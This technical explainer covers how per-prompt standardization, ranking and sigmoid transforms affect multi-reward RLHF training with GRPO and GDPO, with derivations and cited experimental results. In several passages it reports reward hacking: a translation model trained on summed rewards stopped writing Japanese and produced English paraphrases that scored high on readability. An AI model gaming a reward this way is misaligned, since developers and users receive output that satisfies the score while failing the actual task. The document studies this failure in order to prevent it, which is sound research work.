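# Standardizing, Ranking and Sigmoid-Transforming Rewards per Prompt Before Adding Them

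## Why scores from different reward models cannot simply be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback further trains a language model that has already learned to continue text. The language model writes responses to prompts, a *reward model* scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Its developers usually fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better. The language model in training is called the *policy*, π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

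Developers usually want a model to meet several *criteria*. A chat assistant should be helpful and harmless, and a model that operates software tools should pick the right tool and write the call in the required format. Each criterion usually gets its own reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as adding these rewards and then running a standard algorithm on the total. But the rewards come from programs that share no unit, and in the total, a success on one criterion can hide a failure on another. Many developers therefore transform the scores for each prompt before adding them.

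### What a score means

Most learned reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. In its original form, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden strength p > 0, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

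The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split between annotators. If y scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73 percent of them will prefer y, and if y scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. To fit the model, developers collect pairs in which a person has marked a winner and a loser, then minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

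This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x doesn't change that difference, since (r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Every predicted comparison therefore stays the same, and no amount of comparison data can determine c(x), which is called the *per-prompt offset*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions that differ only by such an offset as equivalent. Because of this offset, a response that scores 3.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores −0.4 on another.

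In practice the offset carries some information, even when training does not determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent that a reward model scored highest. Humans had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. With raw scores, six reward models selected sets with mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt preserved the order within every prompt but lowered the selected sets' mean ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was at least 0.15 points even for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss left the offset free. This is a reason to keep the offset when filtering a dataset across prompts, though it can be ignored when choosing among responses to one prompt.

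Bradley–Terry fixes the unit of the scores: doubling every score would turn a predicted 73 percent preference into 88 percent. If two reward models fitted their data perfectly, both would score responses in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one response to another. But log-odds measure how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. If annotators agree almost unanimously that a missing bracket breaks a format but split over which of two medical answers is more useful, the score gap will be larger for format than for usefulness.

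Actual reward models also differ more than in this ideal case, since they come from different training objectives and some rewards are pass/fail checks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) treats their scale as arbitrary, so a model's scores can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant without changing their meaning. In that paper, a measure of occupational bias built from score margins was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, but this gap is little evidence of which model is more biased. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that even within a single model, the sign of a score difference is more reliable than its size, because training on comparisons mainly teaches order.

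### What training does with the scores

A policy trained only to raise its score drifts toward odd text that the reward model misjudges. The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. Let u(x, y) stand for whatever number the developer builds from the rewards. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

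The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero only when π and π₀ are the same distribution, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution, and a short derivation gives it. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting u = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in full, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a compact proof, for a finite set of responses, that no other policy does as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as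 Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. On that reading, choosing u means choosing what to condition on.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)-u(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

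If u is a weighted sum of rewards, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, and each reward model has its own offset cᵢ(x), the offsets change every response's total by the same amount, w₁c₁(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x). This amount cancels in the difference, so the offsets don't affect the trained policy.

Applying a nonlinear transform before adding rewards can make the ranking depend on a constant offset in one of them. Suppose two responses have helpfulness scores of 2 and 0, and the developer applies a sigmoid. The transformed scores are 0.88 and 0.50, a gap of 0.38. Adding an offset of 4 to both original scores changes the transformed scores to 0.998 and 0.982, a gap of only 0.016. If the transformed harmlessness reward favours the other response by 0.1, the more helpful response ranks first without the offset and second with it, although human comparisons could not distinguish the two helpfulness models. *Transforming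 and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that any nonlinear transform has this sensitivity. Its log-sigmoid transform avoids the problem by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same offset, so it cancels.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. Training algorithms work from samples. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a *group* of G responses. The developer scores each one, here with the total s_j = w₁r₁(x, y_j) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y_j), and computes its *advantage*:

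$$A_j=\frac{s_j-\mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the penalty did not complicate the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* says that comparing responses within a group suits reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. Offsets also cancel here, since adding c to every s_j adds c to the mean.

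Dividing by the standard deviation of the *total* also discards the size of the gap between responses. Liu and colleagues consider two responses and two pass/fail rewards. Whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, so meeting both criteria is reinforced no more strongly than meeting one.

### Scale mismatch

In a sum, the reward that varies most within the group controls the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved how strongly. As the group grows, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage approaches

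$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this is just σᵢ/σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The developer gave them equal weights and got something close to training on one reward. A worked group of four responses and three rewards in *CorrGRPO* (2026) is similarly lopsided, with the third reward's variance making up about 91 percent of the total's.

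A reward's mean and nominal range are poor guides to how much it will influence training on a sum of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two scores started at nearly the same averages, 0.65 and 0.67. GRPO on their sum raised readability to 0.90 but lowered accuracy to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One output, which scored 0.99 for readability, was a simple English paraphrase of the English source. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

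The damage varied. With the Japanese model Sarashina, readability also had the larger standard deviation throughout training, and accuracy again fell, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge preferred the trained model's output 66 percent of the time. A difference in spread determines which reward training favours, and the harm depends on how much the policy can exploit that reward.

*Two is better than one* (2026) found the same imbalance in the gradients. It combined a voting reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty whose scale depends on the vocabulary. When the two were added without normalization, the certainty reward dominated the gradient on each token by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy on later tests suffered. The argument for rescaling within each group is that the spread of rewards changes from prompt to prompt and during training, while hand-set weights can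 correct only a constant difference in scale.

### Compensation between criteria

A *compensatory sum* is a total in which a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. A *conjunctive reward* is high only when the response meets every criterion, like a logical AND. Responses A and B below come from an example by Wang and colleagues that shows the difference. Each probability is the chance that the response beats an acceptable reference response on that criterion. Response C, added here, shows what happens when the developer doubles the weight on helpfulness.

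| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of log-odds | Sum, helpfulness doubled | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 6.59 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 4.19 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.45 | 3.28 | 6.75 | 0.44 |

The plain sum gives A and B the same score, although B loses to the reference on helpfulness more often than it wins. The last column treats the two judgements as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives A a value 1.8 times B's. Both rewards are already in log-odds, so a difference in units doesn't explain the tie. Doubling the weight on helpfulness puts A above B, but it also puts C, which fails on harmlessness, above A. Rescaling a reward changes the rate at which one criterion trades against another, but a high score on one can still offset a low score on the other.

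Rubric rewards have the same problem even when every item has the same range. A rubric is a checklist, and usually a judge model marks each item 0 or 1 before a weighted average combines the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies compensation as the weakness of this average, because a response that misses a critical item can make up the lost reward on easier ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a tool-using agent, describes a reward that added points for a correct answer to points for good conduct, such as grounding the answer in retrieved material and avoiding redundant tool calls. A response received its grounding points whether or not the answer was right, and good conduct was often easier to produce than correctness. Still, this sum shaped behaviour better than a reward for correctness alone. Letting a high score on one criterion make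 up for a low score on another is acceptable, even desirable, when both are preferences, such as brevity and detail, but it is a defect when one of them is a requirement.

A gate can enforce a requirement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Conjunctive rewards, such as the minimum of several scores, can also have scale problems. If harmlessness scores run from −8 to −2 and helpfulness scores from 0 to 5, the minimum is always the harmlessness score, so helpfulness has no effect. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore standardizes each reward to deal with scale, and separately adds a prompt-dependent gate and a veto against reward hacking.

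The choice of transform therefore depends on which of these two problems it solves and what information it discards. Per-prompt standardization gives the rewards a common spread but discards their original spread. A rank or quantile keeps the order of the responses but discards the margins between them. One example is the calibrated reward in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is the share of reference responses that a response outscores. Sigmoid transforms flatten the differences among responses that already score well, which may be noise or may be improvements a developer wants.

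## Standardizing each reward over the responses to one prompt

Per-prompt standardization turns each reward's scores into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a response's score is above or below the average for the same prompt. The developer then adds the z-scores instead of the raw scores. Ichihara and colleagues named this method MO-GRPO. Liu and colleagues added one step and named their version GDPO.

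### The procedure

For each prompt x, a training step runs as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of G responses, and each of the n reward functions scores every response.
2. For each reward i separately, the developer computes the mean mᵢ(x) and the standard deviation sᵢ(x) of its G scores, and converts every score to a z-score, zᵢⱼ = (rᵢ(x, yⱼ) − mᵢ(x)) / (sᵢ(x) + ε). The small constant ε, which Ichihara and colleagues set to 0.0001 in their code, prevents division by zero.
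3. The developer multiplies each z-score by the weight of its reward and adds: Aⱼ = w₁z₁ⱼ + … + wₙzₙⱼ.
4. After doing this for every prompt in the batch, the developer subtracts the mean of all these sums and divides by their standard deviation.

MO-GRPO uses equal weights and stops after step 3, while GDPO includes step 4. Z-scores average zero within every group, so the batch mean is already zero and step 4 just divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. That number grows as the developer adds rewards, because a sum of n uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of about √n. Without the division, each new reward would enlarge the updates, much as a higher learning rate would. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without step 4.

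Ordinary GRPO on several rewards adds the raw scores first and standardizes the total once. The two orders can disagree about which responses to reinforce. In this invented group of four responses, helpfulness scores spread 14 times as widely as harmlessness scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | z, helpfulness | z, harmlessness | Standardized, then added | Added, then standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
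| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.16 | 1.10 | −0.07 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.39 | 0.55 | 0.16 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −1.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.6 | 1.16 | −0.55 | 0.61 | 1.19 |

Adding the rewards before standardizing them ranks the responses in the same order as helpfulness alone. Training would still make response 3 more probable, even though it is the least harmless of the four. Standardizing each reward before adding them gives response 3 the lowest advantage.

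### How strongly each reward steers the advantage

When the developer adds first, a reward's correlation with the advantage depends on its spread. For standardizing first, Ichihara and colleagues prove that the spread drops out:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{n+Y}}.$$

Here Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. Every z-score has variance 1, so the covariance of zᵢ with the sum of all the z-scores is 1 + Zᵢ, and the variance of that sum is n + Y. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the formula. Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for infinitely large groups, but the same algebra holds in a finite group for the correlations measured in that group.

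If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to 1/√n. For the two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, adding them before standardizing gave correlations with the advantage of about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward first makes both correlations 1/√2, or about 0.71.

With exactly two rewards whose correlation is ρ, each one's correlation with the advantage is √((1 + ρ)/2), so they always have equal influence. That influence shrinks as they conflict more, from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.50 at ρ = −0.5 and 0.22 at ρ = −0.9. With three or more rewards, the influences can differ. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, perhaps because both partly measure length, and neither correlates with the third. The formula gives 0.87 for each of the overlapping rewards and 0.46 for the third. Ichihara and colleagues describe the rewards' influence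 as roughly equal, apart from some effect of correlation, but here that effect is almost a factor of two. Standardization corrects for differences in spread, but it still counts a property twice if two rewards measure it.

### Invariance to positive rescaling

Suppose a developer replaces a reward r by r′ = a·r + b, with a > 0. Over the group, the mean becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s. The new z-score is

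$$\frac{(a\,r+b)-(a\,m+b)}{a\,s}=\frac{r-m}{s},$$

which is the old one. Since this holds for every reward, the advantages stay exactly the same however the developer rescales any of them. The constants a and b may even differ from prompt to prompt, so the result also covers the per-prompt offset.

If the rewards are added before they are standardized, rescaling one of them can change which response has the higher total. Suppose response y scores d₁ points higher than y′ on one reward and a smaller d₂ points lower on another, so y has the higher total. Multiplying the second reward by any number above d₁/d₂ gives y′ the higher total, even though the second reward still ranks all responses in the same order.

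The constant ε breaks the invariance when a reward's spread is very small. If the reward's standard deviation in the group is 0.0001, an ε of the same size halves its z-scores, and multiplying the reward by 1,000 restores them almost fully. The proof also covers only linear changes. Exponentiating a reward keeps the order of the responses but changes the relative distances between their rewards, and therefore the z-scores.

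### The bandit and translation experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a noisy payoff. Each of the 50 arms had a hidden true value, and three rewards measured this value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first, which made the two conflict. With groups of 8 and five random seeds, GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

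Much of this is due to the set-up, in which the reward with the widest spread happens to be the noisiest. For a large group of arms drawn at random, raising an arm's true value by 1 raises the raw total by 2.9, while the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 9.1. The same change raises the sum of z-scores by 1.6, with a noise standard deviation of 0.7. Standardizing therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.3 to 2.3. But it would also give more influence to a reward whose small spread was mostly noise, because z-scores don't separate noise from real differences in quality.

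The next table compares the two orders on the English-to-Japanese translation task. The last column shows how often the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | added first | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | standardized first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
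| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | added first | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | standardized first | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | added first | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | standardized first | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Llama had stopped writing Japanese under GRPO because doing so raised its readability score, but it kept writing Japanese when the developers standardized the rewards before adding them. For the sentence that the GRPO policy had paraphrased in English, the MO-GRPO policy wrote a clumsy Japanese translation. The translation scored 0.69 for accuracy and 0.40 for readability, compared with 0.57 and 0.99 for the paraphrase. Sarashina improved on both rewards, and its accuracy of 0.69 was close to the 0.70 it reached when trained on accuracy alone.

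For Qwen, MO-GRPO hardly changed either score, yet the judge preferred its output 88.8 percent of the time. Neither reward measured what the judge liked, so the judge's percentages are weak evidence about how well the method balances the two rewards. Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. The problem was also milder with larger models. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering its accuracy.

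Translation into Chinese gave a clearer measure of the damage, because a program can detect the language of the output. Untrained Llama failed to write Chinese 14.7 percent of the time. GRPO raised this to 68.7 percent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 percent. The judge preferred GRPO's translations 33.2 percent of the time and MO-GRPO's 71.7 percent. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 percent and MO-GRPO's to 0.6 percent, and the judge preferred their translations 71.5 and 74.0 percent of the time, respectively. The repair closed most of the gap between the two methods. Standardizing limits how much a faulty reward can distort training, which helps most when the developer doesn't yet know about the fault.

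Ichihara and colleagues also compared MO-GRPO with a version that standardizes each reward using the same mean and standard deviation for every prompt, estimated once on older data. Neither showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it in every group. The argument for recomputing is that fixed constants can become inaccurate when the text changes. For Llama, average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social-media text.

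When two rewards conflict, standardizing them can also keep training from improving either one much. In an instruction-following test, a reward model tended to favour long answers, while the second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score only from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its length score at 0.42. GRPO raised the reward-model score to 5.56 but let the length score fall to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting model the right outcome when rewards conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers and could tolerate longer ones would disagree.

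In the extreme case of a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. With two equally weighted rewards, the better response therefore gets an advantage of 1.41 if the rewards agree, and both responses get zero if they disagree. Even so, MO-GRPO with groups of two raised Sarashina's accuracy to 0.68 and its readability to 0.75, close to the results with groups of six. GRPO did almost as well with groups of two, reaching 0.67 and 0.77. GRPO's accuracy fell below the untrained model's only in larger groups, where the size of the score differences also matters.

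### Do more distinct advantages mean better ones?

Liu and colleagues also argue for this change, but because standardizing the total gives different combinations of rewards identical advantages. In their example of two responses and two pass/fail rewards, standardizing each reward first gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 for meeting one criterion and 1.41 for meeting both, while standardizing the total gives it 0.71 in both cases. Across all possible outcomes for two responses, GRPO produces two distinct sets of advantages and GDPO produces three, and the difference grows with more responses or rewards.

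In the two-response example the extra distinction is useful, since meeting both criteria should count for more. In the three-response example, GDPO with equal weights assigns zero to every response, as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues say that its advantages are nonzero. The first two responses meet only the first criterion and the last meets only the second, so each has a total of 1. The z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so they cancel when added. This happens whenever every response in a group has the same total on two rewards, since one reward is then a constant minus the other.

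In other groups, GDPO does give different advantages to responses with equal totals. Suppose that, of four responses, the first meets only criterion A, the second and third meet only criterion B, and the fourth meets neither. Adding the rewards before standardizing gives advantages of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and −1.50, while standardizing each reward first gives 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37. The first response now gets a higher advantage than the second and third because fewer responses met A than B. The developer probably wants this if A is correctness and B is format, but probably not if A is format and B is correctness.

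If a share p of the group meets a pass/fail criterion, the z-scores of passing and failing responses differ by about 1/√(p(1 − p)). The difference is smallest, at 2, when half the group passes, and it grows as p approaches 0 or 1, so rare successes and rare failures count for more.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the complaint to continuous rewards. It proves that when the developer adds the scores before standardizing, and the other responses in the group stay the same, any two sets of scores with the same total give a response the same advantage. This follows from adding the scores, and a developer who believes that the total measures quality wants equal totals to count equally. The number of distinct advantages is also a poor way to judge a method, since adding a small random number to every score would make all of them distinct. The new distinctions are useful only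 if training on them gives a better model.

### GDPO's results

The tool-calling experiment used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs. On a public test of function calling, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and its rate of correct format was 80.7 percent with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The larger model improved less, with GDPO reaching 40.9 percent accuracy and 82.2 percent correct format, compared with 39.2 and 81.6 percent for GRPO.

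The mathematics experiment used one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Each cell below shows accuracy for GRPO and then GDPO, with the higher figure in bold.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 / **86.2** | **94.1** / 93.9 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| AIME | 23.1 / **29.4** | 50.2 / **53.1** | 54.6 / **56.9** |
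| AMC | 64.5 / **69.0** | 83.8 / **84.0** | **85.2** / 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 / **44.0** | 53.2 / **53.8** | **52.4** / 51.9 |
| Olympiad | 44.3 / **46.6** | **60.2** / 59.7 | 66.8 / **67.5** |

GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie. GDPO was consistently more accurate only with the smallest model, although Liu and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms GRPO. On AIME, a hard competition, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training, when they could write longer answers. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all fifteen comparisons. For example, the 7B model exceeded it in 0.2 percent of AIME responses after training with GDPO, against 2.1 percent with GRPO.

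This pattern may arise because standardizing each reward separately gives failures more weight as they become rarer. With the 1.5B model, nearly all responses met the length limit after about 100 steps. Suppose that in a group of 16, half the answers are correct and one response is too long. If the rewards are added before standardizing, being too long lowers a response's advantage as much as being wrong does. If each reward is standardized first, being too long lowers the advantage by 4.0 and being wrong lowers it by 1.9. GDPO therefore heavily penalizes the last few violations of a nearly satisfied criterion, which does not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

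The coding results with three rewards look similar. These rewards measured the share of test cases passed, length (counted only if the code passed every test) and freedom from runtime and compilation errors. GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks (67.8, 65.6, 69.4 and 45.1 percent) were nearly the same as GRPO's (68.1, 65.6, 69.5 and 44.4 percent), but GDPO had fewer overlong responses and fewer errors on all four. With only the first two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was higher on every benchmark, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, while GRPO had slightly fewer overlong responses on two of them.

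### Changing only the order of operations

Three ablations from 2026, experiments that remove one component and keep the rest, test the order of standardizing and adding in other settings. *Two is better than one* reports the most tightly controlled of them. Its two rewards measured agreement among sampled answers and the model's certainty. The runs used the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds, and differed only in how the two rewards were turned into an advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0 percent with separate standardization and 69.4 percent without it. By step 280 it had fallen to 67.2 and 46.5 percent, so the order affected stability far more than peak accuracy.

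Ye and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to caption images, with rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. The full method raised the model's score for correct and complete description from 43.3 before training to 52.0. Adding the rewards before standardizing them lowered the score to 38.0 and made the captions shorter, even though all three rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

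*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once, with rewards for correctness and speed. Adding the rewards before standardizing, instead of standardizing each one separately, lowered both accuracy on GSM8K, from 90.3 to 85.3 percent, and speed, from 5.58 to 4.96 tokens per pass.

Hu and colleagues also found fewer near-ties among advantages when they standardized the rewards before adding them, which fits the argument about distinct advantages. But changing the order affects both the number of distinct advantages and each reward's influence on them. Ichihara and colleagues' fixed-scale test comes closest to separating these effects, because constants can balance the rewards without standardizing them within groups. It worked almost as well, which suggests that balancing the rewards produced most of the improvement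 in the translation task.

The order also matters when rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that negative covariance can shrink the standard deviation of the total towards zero. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.98, their total has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Standardizing the total then multiplies its small differences by five. Standardizing each reward separately avoids this problem, but a single reward can also have a standard deviation near zero.

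*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also standardized its rewards separately, combining a learned Bradley–Terry preference reward with a pass/fail checklist for generated images. Training on either reward alone lowered performance on the other, but training on both raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5 percent and the preference score by 3.5 percent.

At least one source, *What Broke & Why*, reports the contrary in its chapter on GDPO, titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". One practitioner did the book's runs with one or a few GPUs, so they are weak evidence about how often GDPO fails. The book recommends gating the reward on correctness when a policy exploits a sum of several rewards.

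### What standardization discards

Converting scores to z-scores removes four pieces of information. Losing two of them, the per-prompt offset and the unit of measurement, usually does no harm, because the offset doesn't affect how responses to the same prompt compare and the unit is often arbitrary.

The absolute level can matter more. If three responses have harmlessness scores of −8, −7 and −6, their z-scores are −1, 0 and 1. Scores of 4, 5 and 6 give the same result. Training therefore reinforces the least harmful of three harmful responses as strongly as the best of three harmless ones. With pass/fail rewards, the z-scores are all zero whether every response passes or every response fails. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent while a 7B model trained on a single pass/fail reward for correct answers. Accuracy stopped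 improving over the same period.

Standardization also discards how much the responses differed on this prompt. Harmlessness scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 again become −1, 0 and 1. This loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation, since subtracting the mean leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the handling of the standard deviation as the difference between the objectives of three popular training algorithms.

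### A KL penalty that changes with the prompt

The effect of dividing by s(x) becomes clearer in the penalized objective that training tries to maximize. Take one reward, hold its mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) fixed, and ignore ε. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)-m(x)}{s(x)}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{s(x)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-m(x)-\beta\,s(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big).$$

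Neither m(x) nor 1/s(x) depends on the policy, so standardizing the reward gives the same optimal policy for this prompt as keeping the raw reward and changing the KL penalty from β to β·s(x). That policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(β·s(x))).

So the penalty is weak on prompts whose responses get similar scores and strong on prompts whose responses get widely different scores. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one standard deviation higher than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability, whether that standard deviation is 2 points or 0.05. For a pass/fail reward, s(x) = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's pass rate. The effective penalty on a prompt that the policy passes 1 percent of the time is one-fifth of the penalty on one it passes half the time.

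In training, s(x) is computed from a sample of the current policy's responses, so the effective penalty also changes as the policy changes. GDPO's last step divides every advantage by a number b that is the same for the whole batch, which makes the effective penalty β·b·s(x). This penalty still differs between prompts because s(x) does.

This result holds only if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardizing, dividing by the standard deviation rescales both. For pass/fail rewards, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that the penalty's gradient is then multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the penalty's strength still varies across prompts and during training.

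With several rewards, standardization also determines how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. If their standard deviations on a prompt are 2 and 0.1, then 0.1 points of harmlessness offset 2 points of helpfulness. On a prompt where both standard deviations are 2, it takes 2 points of harmlessness. The developer didn't choose these exchange rates, which depend on how much the sampled responses happened to differ.

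## When dividing by the standard deviation misleads

A reward's standard deviation within a group can be small because nearly every response passes a check, or because a reward model scores all the responses nearly alike. Dividing by such a small number turns rare or tiny differences into large advantages. This helps training only if those differences are real and matter.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

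Suppose a check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a share p of the responses pass. The mean score is p. A pass lies 1 − p above the mean and a failure lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives

$$z_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad z_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

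*SPPO* (2026) derives these values for large groups, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the exact values for k passes among N responses.

| Pass rate p | Pass | Failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 | 10 |

A pass rate of 0.01 also produces a gap of 10, but there the rare pass gets 9.95 and each failure gets −0.10.

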